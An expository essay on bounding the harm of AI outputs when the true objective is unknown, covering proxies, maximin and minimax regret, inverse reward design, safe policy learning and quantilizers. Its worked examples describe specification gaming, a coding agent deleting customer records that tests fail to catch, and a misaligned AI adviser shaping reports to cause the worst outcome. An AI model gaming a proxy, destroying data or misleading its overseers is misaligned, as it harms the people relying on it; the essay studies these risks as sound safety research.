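# Bounding the harm of AI outputs when the true objective is unknown

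## What it means to bound a harm that is not fully specified

An AI system that writes code, answers questions or steers a machine can usually choose among many outputs, and the people who deploy it want some assurance that its choice will not do serious damage. A bound on harm is a number that the damage, or the chance of damage, will not exceed, together with the reasons for believing so. For most AI systems, nobody has fully specified what counts as damage. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked how much they can still prove without a full specification.

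A *candidate* is an output the system could choose. Its *true harm* is how much harm it does, judged by the standard people would endorse. The system can compute at most part of the true harm, but it can compute a *proxy*, a score that stands in for what people want, such as a reward model's rating or a safety classifier's output.

The same split appears across the literature, with small differences. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies language models that draw several responses and return one. It assumes that the true reward and a yes-or-no safety function are unknown, and that the system has only a learned version of each. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the system has, and an implicit reward, which it lacks.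 Some papers use reward and others use cost, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

The gap matters because a system that searches hard for a high score can find candidates whose score does not reflect their true cost. Carey cites a learning system that played the racing game Coastrunners and collected points by driving in a small circle over a single boost, without finishing the race. This was harmless, but the same kind of gap could cause harm in a system with access to real databases or machinery.

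### A coding agent with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 candidate changes to a codebase. Of these, 999 are harmless and one deletes customer records, which does 1,000 units of harm under the true objective. The agent's proxy is the number of tests a change passes, one of the proxies that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests for a coding agent. No test checks for deleted records, so the destructive change may pass as many tests as any other, or more.

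Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 candidate changes. One would delete records, which counts as 1,000 units of harm, and the other 999 are harmless. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the average harm is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, the largest possible harm is 1,000, and the chance of losing the records is 0.1%. If it instead picks the change that passes the most tests, the harm is 1,000 when that change is the destructive one and 0 otherwise. A bound on harm therefore applies to a way of choosing among candidates, since the same 1,000 candidates can be nearly safe under one way of choosing and disastrous under another.

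### Three measures of harm

*Expected harm* is the probability-weighted average of the true harm a choice could cause. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring deployed AI systems, uses this measure when it defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. The EU's AI Act defines risk more loosely, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without fixing how to combine them (European Commission, *Article 3*). Multiplying the two gives an expectation, but a regulator could also read the definition as requiring two separate numbers.

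It is useful to consider the probability and severity of harm separately because very different risks can have the same expected harm. A uniform choice among 1,000 changes that each slow the software down slightly, with a harm of 1 each, has an expected harm of 1. So does a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the records, with a harm of 1,000. Few operators would consider the two equivalent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises the same problem for AI evaluation in general, since a system can have an excellent average score and still fail rarely and severely. It notes that nuclear regulators, who face a comparable problem, do not judge safety by expected outcomes.

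*Worst-case harm* is the largest true harm over a stated set of possibilities. The set is essential to the definition, and leaving it out causes much confusion.

*Probability of harm* is the chance that a yes-or-no harm event follows from a candidate. Someone must specify the event, but they don't need a scale of how bad it is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that harm be representable as a binary variable, and leaves open which definition from philosophy or causal modelling a developer uses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) likewise lets the designer choose the event, but measures how much a prediction raises the event's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) compared with the system abstaining. On that scale, a step from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 1 to 100 counts the same as a step from 1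 to 100 to 1 to 10. Comparing with abstention also avoids attributing to the system harm that would have happened anyway.

### How the measures constrain one another

Two inequalities link the measures, and both take a line or two to prove.

Write *C* for the true cost and *H* for the harm event. Suppose the cost never exceeds some ceiling *M*, and is zero whenever *H* does not happen. Then in every possible outcome *C* is at most *M* if *H* happens and 0 if it does not, and averaging over outcomes gives

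E[*C*] ≤ *M* × P(*H*).

In the coding example, the right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the expected harm because the only harmful change causes the maximum harm of 1,000. An engineer who knows *M* can use the inequality to turn a limit on the probability of harm into a limit on expected harm. If *M* were a million, the same 0.1% probability would allow expected harm of up to 1,000. If harm has no maximum, a small probability of harm does not limit expected harm.

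The link in the other direction is Markov's inequality. It holds for any cost that is never negative. Outcomes with a cost of at least *k* contribute at least *k* × P(*C* ≥ *k*) to the average, and the remaining outcomes cannot contribute less than nothing, so

P(*C* ≥ *k*) ≤ E[*C*] / *k*.

With expected harm 1, Markov's inequality gives a chance of at most 0.1% for a harm of 1,000 or more, which is again exact. For a harm of 100 or more it gives 1%, ten times the true figure. The bound is usually loose like this because it uses only the average, so it must hold even for the least favourable way of spreading that average over outcomes.

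Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error under safety limits, often rely on this link. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a limit on the chance of *ever* entering an unsafe state is hard to optimise directly. Some researchers therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than that chance, by Markov's inequality with *k* = 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this idea into the cost function. For a run of *T* + 1 steps and a tolerated probability δ, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(*T* + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(*T* + 1). Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and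 so is the chance of any unsafe step.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ also limits the chance of harm to δ, but it is sometimes much too strict. For example, if a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling into a ditch and then lies there for 100 steps, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. A limit of δ = 0.01 on that number rules out the robot's behaviour, even though its chance of harm is a tenth of the limit.

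A limit on expected harm can also be too lax when individual runs matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "left", which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and "right". If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. If only *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Average damage is still 5, but it reaches 10 or more in (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, of episodes, compared with the upper limit of 50% given by Markov's inequality.

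### Four things a worst case can range over

If the engineers know that exactly one of the 1,000 changes is destructive, but not which, there are 1,000 possible true cost functions, one for each change. A uniform random choice has expected harm 1 under every one of them, so its worst case is 1. Choosing the change with the most passed tests has expected harm 0 under 999 of the functions and 1,000 under the last, so its worst case is 1,000. Randomness helps here because each cost function makes only one change destructive, and the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Carey scores strategies this way, by their lowest average performance over all the implicit rewards that the problem allows.

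A worst case over *hypotheses* compares complete accounts of how the world works and which outcomes are harmful. For example, the evidence so far might fit both the hypothesis that a clean-up script points at a scratch folder and the hypothesis that it points at the live database. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well. One member is correct, but nobody knows which. If nine members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is about 9%, which is a serious underestimate if the tenth is right. The highest estimate is never below the correct member's, so it is a valid upper bound, though often a very cautious one. The paper's actual results also account for some hypotheses being more plausible than others.

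Even when the cost function and the hypothesis are fixed, the outcome still depends on chance. A worst case over *outcomes* is the largest cost that could occur, which for the uniform choice is 1,000. It would still be 1,000 if the agent had a million candidates and only one destroyed data, because a worst case over outcomes does not account for how unlikely each outcome is. The strictest constraints in the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui are of this kind, requiring the cost to stay under a threshold with probability 1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly offers a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected cost of a policy but not the cost of each run.

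That paper also separates its limit on cost from a claim about *data sequences*. A system that learns may receive a misleading sample. If the coding agent estimates the danger from a log of 100 earlier changes, each drawn uniformly from the same 1,000, the chance that the log contains no loss of data is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An agent that trusts such a log will estimate expected harm at zero. A guarantee over every data sequence has to hold for those logs too. Most published guarantees are weaker and hold with high probability over the data. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the limit on expected cost holds for all the selected episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This probability is over the randomness of learning, so δ doesn't measure how often the deployed policy causes harm. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues for data that need not be independent have the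 same form, with 1 − δ.

An analyst can also combine worst cases. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economic model of a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned, computes a payoff that assumes the worst about both the facts and the report that an all-knowing, misaligned AI chooses based on those facts. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "worst-case guarantee" alone which of these claims someone has proved.

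### Why every bound needs an assumption

If the true cost may be any function at all, no rule for choosing among the candidates can guarantee a finite bound on expected harm. Any rule must give some candidate a probability *p* above zero. For any number *B*, however large, a cost function that assigns *B*/*p* to that candidate and zero to the others makes the expected harm exactly *B*. The argument also applies to doing nothing, which is itself a candidate, unless we assume that doing nothing is safe. As Carey puts it, with an unlimited set of implicit rewards, no strategy can assure good performance.

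Knowing only that the cost is at most *M* does not help much, because the cost could equal *M* for every candidate, which leaves *M* itself as the best available bound. Data alone do not help much either, because a cost function can agree with every label people have supplied and still be enormous for an unlabelled candidate. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the labelled cases relate to the new one. Bengio raises the practical version of this problem in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, where he describes safety tests as spot checks. A test that finds no problem does not show what the system will do in conditions the testers did not try.

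Even a reasonable assumption can be harmful if it is wrong. If the engineers are wrong and 50 of the 1,000 changes destroy data, the uniform choice has an expected harm of 50, even though the arithmetic that gave 1 was correct.

Five views of the problem differ mainly in what they assume. Planning for the worst objective that fits the evidence requires that the true cost function belong to a stated set. Staying close to trusted behaviour requires a base distribution, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, whose own expected true cost is low. *New paper* (2015), the research institute MIRI's announcement of a method called the quantilizer, stresses how strongly the method depends on that distribution. Weighing hypotheses requires that the system consider the correct hypothesis and give it a prior probability above zero. Calibrating caution on labelled harm requires that the labels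 be right and that new cases come from the same process as the labelled ones. The argument that no fixed objective is safe for a very capable system rests on a pessimistic assumption. In the simplest theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the assumption is that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other.

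## Choosing for the worst objective that fits the evidence

Instructions and behaviour rarely single out one objective. A system can keep every objective that fits the evidence and choose the action whose worst result across them is least bad. If the true objective is among them, that worst result bounds the action's harm, and nobody has to estimate how likely each objective is.

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to free up space on a server that holds years of old logs. The request fits two objectives, one that treats the logs as junk and one that treats them as something somebody needs. The agent can delete the logs (A), compress them, which makes them slower to read (B), or clear only temporary files (C). A negative payoff is a harm.

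| Action | Logs are junk | Somebody needs them | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Expected payoff (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 10 | −20 | −20 | 21 | 7 |
| B: compress | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5.4 |
| C: clear temporary files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the action whose lowest payoff is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into decision theory in the 1940s. Here the maximin choice is C, whose payoff is 1 whatever the operator meant.

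*Minimax regret*, which the economist Jürg Niehans and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed around 1950, compares each action with the best action for the same objective. The regret of an action *a* under an objective *r* is

regret(*a*, *r*) = max over *b* of *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*),

and the rule chooses the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest. If the logs are junk, the best payoff is 10, so A has a regret of 0, B of 4 and C of 9. If somebody needs them, the best payoff is 1, and the regrets are 21, 1 and 0. The rule chooses B, whose regret never exceeds 4.

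*Expected utility* weights each payoff by the probability of its objective. If the probability that the logs are junk is 0.9, A scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than B or C.

The three rules also give different guarantees. Maximin limits harm, while minimax regret limits only the shortfall from the best available action. If every action were terrible under some objective, an action with low regret could be terrible too. Expected utility limits only average harm, and A still does 20 units of harm one time in ten.

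An agent that may randomise can lower its largest regret from 4 to 3.5 by choosing A with probability 1/8 and B otherwise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), a statistical paper on choosing treatments from imperfect data, similarly shows that the minimax-regret policy randomises when the data leave it unclear whether a treatment helps or hurts. These guarantees hold only on average over the random choices, and the agent here still has a 1 in 8 chance of deleting the logs on any run.

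### Building the set by asking questions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) shows how an agent can work with a reward it knows only partly. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each action. The agent in the paper knows how its actions change the state, but has only upper and lower limits on the reward for each pair of state and action. These limits can come from an expert, from answers to questions or from watching people act.

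Let *f* list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward *r* is then *r*·*f*, the sum of reward times frequency over all pairs. Its largest regret over the set *R* is

MR(*f*, *R*) = max over *r* in *R* and rival policies *g* of (*r*·*g* − *r*·*f*).

If the maximum regret of a policy *f* is δ, no policy beats *f* by more than δ under any reward in the set. To find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, the program first solves the problem for a short list of rewards and rival policies. It then searches for the reward and rival that give the resulting policy the most regret, adds them to the list and solves again. It stops when the search finds no pair that gives more regret than those already on the list.

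The program also chooses which questions to ask, each about whether some reward is at least a given number. The most successful strategy asks about pairs that matter to the current policy or to its strongest rival. In 20 random processes with 50 unknown rewards each, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the largest regret to zero. The total width of the limits on the rewards was still 68% of its starting value, so the agent could prove that its policy was optimal without knowing most of what people wanted. In a simulated server-allocation problem, the program asked about only around 12% of the 900 pairs. The simulated users always answered correctly, but real people would not always do so.

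*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a minimax regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, and that a small bound does not show that the system has learned what people value. In the log example, suppose the agent can also pay for a permanent archive, which is worth −30 if the logs are junk and 12 if somebody needs them. The archive has a largest regret of 40, so the agent rejects it. But adding the archive raises B's largest regret to 12 and C's to 11, so the agent switches from B to C.

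The search for the worst reward also has to succeed. Regan and Boutilier could compute it exactly only for small processes. Their faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average for minimax regret, but it errs on the low side, so it gives an estimate rather than an upper bound. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the rule to agents that may learn the wrong goal in training. One of its definitions accepts a policy slightly worse than the best but assumes an exact search for the worst case, while others also allow an inexact search.

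### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers often do write down a complete reward function, but only with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they were designing for. In symbols,

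P(*w̃* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *V*),

where *w̃* is the written reward, *w* the true one, *M* the environment the designer had in mind, and *V* the true reward that a robot following *w̃* would be expected to collect in *M*. The number β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over true rewards into a posterior.

Suppose a robot encounters lava, but its designer pictured only grass and dirt. No lava appeared in *M*, so the reward for lava had no effect on behaviour there, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose that prior is uniform from −10 to 10. A straight path takes 5 steps and crosses one lava cell, a detour takes 9 steps, and each step has a reward of −1. The expected reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward compares −5 with −9 and drives through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case uses −10 for lava,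 so it compares −15 with −9 and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each cell instead of the cell's terrain type, and the designer had built no detector for lava. The robot that treated the reward as evidence about the true objective entered lava in fewer runs than one that followed the reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

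The robot planned against the worst reward in a sample from the posterior, so a danger that no sampled reward reflected could not affect the plan. Planning worked much better when the robot took the worst reward separately at each step, probably because no single sampled reward then had to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. Regan and Boutilier reject step-by-step worst cases for minimax regret, because there may be no single objective that is that bad everywhere.

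The method avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. If the unknown cell held gold worth 10, the cautious robot would still take the detour and end 14 points worse off. The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, terrain is encoded by colour values, and probably no reward in their linear family would represent what the designer wants.

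Rewards written for several environments further narrow the set of objectives that fit the evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as separate evidence about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about designers and likewise needs a prior over true rewards.

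### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what people do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards fit the same behaviour under different assumptions about how people choose. If people are Boltzmann-rational, which means they choose better actions more often according to a specific formula, then all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. If people always act optimally, their behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. This matters for harm because the behaviour of someone who makes no mistakes doesn't show which mistakes would be minor and which disastrous.

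Even the favourable result fails when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and to outcome Y otherwise. Behaviour depends on the average reward, which is 0 whether the rewards for X and Y are 10 and −10, 0 and 0, or −10 and 10, so all three fit the same behaviour. If the action later always leads to X, they give 10, 0 and −10. Skalse and Abate measure disagreement between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1. They prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, even a small one in a single state, rewards that fit the old behaviour can differ by the full 1. The same holds for almost any environment if the rate at which people discount the future changes.

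A system that plans for the worst can include all these rewards, though it will then act more cautiously. This does not protect it if its model of human behaviour is wrong, because the true reward may then be missing from the set. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that arbitrarily small errors in observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. For example, people who barely prefer one policy to another behave almost like people who barely prefer the reverse, although the two rewards rank the policies in opposite order. Little is at stake in that example, but they also show that a slightly wrong discount rate can cause a large error, and estimates of how people discount vary widely. A wrong guess about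 how noisy Boltzmann-rational choices are is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. These results describe what can go wrong when all rewards are considered, and Skalse and Abate note that considering fewer might avoid some of these problems, if the true reward is still included.

Preference ratings for language models also leave the true objective uncertain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons between answers generally fit many reward functions equally well, and identify a single one only if the reward of some reference answer is already known. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of the comparisons.

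### Measuring safety against the status quo

Sometimes people know what they value but not what a new policy would lead to. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a fixed rule that American courts use to advise judges on releasing people before trial. The rule always gives the same advice for the same facts, so the records never show what would have happened under different advice. The researchers keep every model of outcomes that fits both the records and a stated assumption, such as that similar cases have similar outcomes, and then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.

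The value of the current rule is known from the records and is the same under every model in the set. Because the current rule was one of the options, the chosen policy's worst-case value is at least as high as the current rule's value. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, so the chosen policy is never worse than the current rule. With limited data, the guarantee only limits the probability that the chosen policy is worse.

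In a numerical example, the best possible policy would improve on the current rule by 4.2%, and the safe policy improves on it by 2.5%. The safe policy gives up more of the possible improvement as the set of models grows. In another example, with two yes-or-no facts about each case, the safe policy cannot depart from the current rule unless the researchers assume that the effects of the two facts are additive.

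Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. When they gave new violent crime a low weight, the method safely classified more people as low-risk. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing scores. For the overall advice on bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. The researchers chose these weights, so the method is safe only relative to them. It also guarantees nothing about how good the current rule is.

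### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

The unknown objective can also belong to an adviser. *Friend or Foe* models a designer who knows what share of patients needs a treatment, but not which patients. Treating a patient scores 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer picks an attribute of the patients, and an AI adviser reports how that attribute relates to need. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned AI aims for the worst result but must match its report to the known overall share, or the designer would catch it.

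Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 10% of them. At best, all marked patients need treatment and the payoff is 0.1. At worst, the AI claims that they all need it when none does, and the payoff is −0.1. The AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% do. As the marked share grows from 0 to 30%, the best-case payoff rises and the worst-case payoff falls by equal amounts, forming a frontier from 0 and 0 with no delegation to 0.3 and −0.3 with full trust.

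The trade-off is worse when 40% of patients need treatment. If the attribute marks 40% of patients, the AI can claim that two-thirds of the unmarked 60% need treatment, which is also 40% of all patients. If the marked patients are really the ones in need, the designer treats the unmarked patients, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6. The best case is only 0.4. Marking just under 20% prevents this lie and gives about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

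A designer who puts weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best should mark 40% of patients if α is below 1/3, about 20% if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and otherwise give the AI nothing. α can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, in which case the rule maximizes expected utility over two extreme types of AI. The worst-case payoffs can be calculated without this probability. Limiting how many decisions the AI can influence limits the harm it can do, but the calculated payoffs depend on the historical figures being right.

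### Objections to planning for the worst

A broad set of objectives can make every action look equally bad. If the agent with the logs must also consider an objective that gives every action a payoff of −1,000, all three actions have the same lowest payoff, and maximin cannot choose between them. Minimax regret still chooses B, because no action would have done better under the new objective. But minimax regret also cannot choose if the set contains, for each action, an objective that gives that action alone a payoff of −1,000 and the others 0. Every action then has a largest regret of 1,000.

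Defenders of the approach reply that a useful set of objectives must come from evidence and assumptions, and that questions can shrink it or a known status quo can break the tie. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits the set with a number δ, the farthest the true average reward may lie from the learned one, so a larger δ hedges more against errors in the learned reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead assumes a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and suggests minimax regret for handling doubt about that correlation. Both methods help, but someone must still choose δ or the range of correlations, and too narrow a choice excludes the true objective.

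Regret also depends on how the objectives are scaled against each other. Multiplying the payoffs in the "somebody needs them" column by 10 raises B's largest regret to 10 and leaves C's at 9, so minimax regret chooses C. Dividing them by 10 instead lowers A's largest regret to 2.1, so the rule chooses A. Neither change affects how that objective ranks the actions, and optimal behaviour would look the same in each case. Maximin chooses C at all three scales, but its choice depends on where each objective's zero is set. Adding 20 to every payoff in the column makes maximin choose B, and adding 40 makes it choose A.

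People can sometimes supply a common scale. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, which measures how strongly they care. A designer can also fix the zero by convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried giving the robot's starting position a value of zero under every reward, so that the robot tends to stay put when very unsure. Giving zero to the typical behaviour from training worked better in their tests. Expected utility has the same scaling problem. If the second column is ten times larger, A's expected payoff drops to −11 and B becomes the best choice.

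The economist John Harsanyi made a different criticism in the 1970s, that maximin lets far-fetched possibilities determine the choice. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin recommends the dull job, because the plane might crash. Likewise, the agent with the logs would choose C under maximin even if the chance that somebody needs them were only one in a million, so the operator would almost always give up 9 points. Minimax regret has the same flaw if the far-fetched objective has high enough stakes.

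A reasonable reply is that airlines have crash statistics, but nobody has comparable figures for what an operator really meant. This reply is strongest when the evidence does little to show which objective is right, and weak when one objective is plainly absurd. Ignoring absurd objectives means judging how probable they are, which gives up part of the appeal of the worst-case approach. Regan and Boutilier mention a compromise, which is to judge a policy by a chosen percentile of its possible values. This can be less pessimistic than maximin, but they point out that it gives no bound on performance.

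### The case for expected harm

Weighting objectives by probability answers Harsanyi's criticism, since an objective with a one-in-a-million chance of being the true one counts for only a millionth of its payoff. Adding a third action also never changes the ranking of the first two, though it can under minimax regret. Savage himself did not endorse minimax regret, as Regan and Boutilier note, and in his 1954 book he derived expected utility from conditions for consistent choice. Someone who chooses C over B in the log example acts as if they maximise expected utility and think there is at least a 5/6 chance that somebody needs the logs. If they do not believe that, they should explain why they choose as if they did.

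A designer can also mix the two approaches. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on training language models with human ratings, derives a cautious score for an uncertain reward *r*:

score = −β log E[exp(−*r*/β)].

The score approaches the expected reward as β grows and the worst-case reward as β approaches zero. With the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, A scores highest at β = 100, B at β = 10 and C at β = 0.1. In the training method, β is the existing penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, so the designer does not have to set the degree of caution separately. This is convenient, but the resulting caution may not suit the harm at stake.

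All of these averages depend on the prior. In the log example, A is best only if the probability that the logs are junk is above 5/6, so lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 makes B better. More data often corrects a poor prior, but not when every objective that still fits the evidence predicts the same data, which is the situation Skalse and Abate describe. The Lavaland robot could see a million maps without lava and still have only its prior beliefs about lava. If lava's average reward under that prior is zero, a robot that maximises expected reward will drive into the first lava it meets whenever that route is shorter.

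## Staying close to behaviour that is already trusted

Planning for the worst and averaging over objectives both start from a set of things people might want. A designer can do without that set when people already have a way to produce outputs they find acceptable. A company whose engineers have edited a codebase for years knows roughly how much damage their edits do, even if nobody can list everything that counts as damage. An AI that only makes edits the engineers might well have made should not do much more damage than they did.

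The *base distribution* is the trusted source of outputs. It assigns probability *D*(*a*) to each candidate output *a*. The *density ratio* of a candidate is the probability that the AI chooses it divided by *D*(*a*). If this ratio is never large, the AI's expected harm cannot be many times that of the base distribution, whatever the true measure of harm is.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into a decision rule in 2015. A *quantilizer* ranks the candidates by proxy score and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by their base probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only candidates the base could produce.

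A candidate that makes the cut has probability *D*(*a*)/*q*, and a rejected one has probability 0. If a candidate straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. So every candidate satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by a cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, and adding up over all candidates, gives

E_Q[*c*] ≤ E_D[*c*] / *q*.

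In the coding example, the base picks each of the 1,000 changes with equal probability, so its expected harm is 1. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps the 100 changes that pass the most tests and picks one of them at random. If the destructive change is among them, the expected harm is 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, and otherwise it is 0. A maximiser does 1,000 units of harm if the destructive change passes the most tests.

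The proof requires no assumptions about the proxy, so the bound holds even if someone designed the proxy to mislead. The bound also applies to the probability of harm, because *c* can be 1 when the harm happens and 0 otherwise. In the example, the chance of losing the records rises from 0.1% to at most 1%. But the bound does not limit the damage on any single run, which can still be 1,000.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

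Suppose a rule *S* must have expected harm at most 10 times the base's for every possible non-negative cost function. If *S*(*a**) is above 10 × *D*(*a**) for some candidate *a**, a cost function that assigns 1/*D*(*a**) to that candidate and 0 to the rest violates this requirement. The base's expected harm is then 1, while that of *S* is *S*(*a**)/*D*(*a**), which is more than 10. So the density ratio *S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*) must be at most 10 for every candidate *a*. A quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score within that limit by giving the top-scoring candidates as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left.

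If a rule might choose a candidate the base never produces, its expected harm has no bound, because that candidate could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the base's expected harm. Some natural designs have this problem. For example, a system could add a bonus to each candidate's proxy score for being likely under the base, then choose the candidate with the highest total. It would still choose a single candidate, so its density ratio would be 1,000 if the base were equally likely to produce each of 1,000 candidates. Carey notes that when actions form a continuum and each has probability zero under the base, the possible loss from such a system is unlimited.

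The designer still has to choose *q*. If the base's expected hidden harm is at most *k*, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in the same units as harm, and that *k* is 1. The top fraction *q* then has an average score of 100 − 50*q*, so the guarantee is

100 − 50*q* − 1/*q*.

This is 49 for plain imitation, 85 for *q* = 0.1 and −0.5 for *q* = 0.01. The best *q* is about 0.14. If *k* were 50 or more, *q* = 1 would be best, because lowering *q* could then add more harm than it adds to the score.

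### When the proxy leaves out benefits

This assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is bad. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 changes do 1,000 units of good that the tests miss, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The base averages zero, but the 100 changes that pass the most tests might all be harmful. A quantilizer can multiply the base's harm while losing the benefits that made the base acceptable. Taylor knew this, and MIRI lists it among the method's weaknesses.

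Carey works out the guarantee under each assumption. If hidden benefits never exceed *b*, the guarantee drops by a further *b* × (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9*b* for *q* = 0.1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only hidden harm has a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or taking the top-scoring action. For example, if no change can do more than 10 units of harm, the top-scoring change is worth at least 100 − 10 = 90, which is higher than any quantilizer's guarantee in the example above.

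Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where the proxy captures nearly all of the benefit and the hidden effects are rare, serious harms. Editing code to pass tests roughly fits this description, but running a company or a government does not, because ordinary decisions there can have large side effects, both good and bad.

### Selecting from samples

*Best-of-N* draws *N* outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways of improving a language model's answers without further training. Best-of-N can return an output *a* only if at least one of the *N* draws produced it. This has probability at most *N* × *D*(*a*) by the union bound (the chance of at least one event is no more than the sum of their chances). The density ratio is therefore at most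 *N*, so expected harm can grow by at most a factor of *N*.

If the destructive change passes the most tests, best-of-10 returns it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, which gives an expected harm of 9.96, just under the limit of 10. Best-of-1,000 has an expected harm of about 632, so it offers little protection.

A quantilizer gets a higher average score than best-of-10 for the same limit on the density ratio. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-10 averages about 91 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 averages 95. A designer can approximate a quantilizer without knowing any of the base's probabilities, by drawing 100 outputs from the base and returning one of the top 10 at random. The expected number of draws that equal *a* is 100 × *D*(*a*), and the system returns each draw with probability at most 1/10, so the density ratio is at most 10.

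*Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, where much of this work first appeared, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for a single answer from a language model, since it is easy to sample answers and rank them. It is harder to know that the model itself is a safe base to sample from.

### A bound that uses the spread of harm

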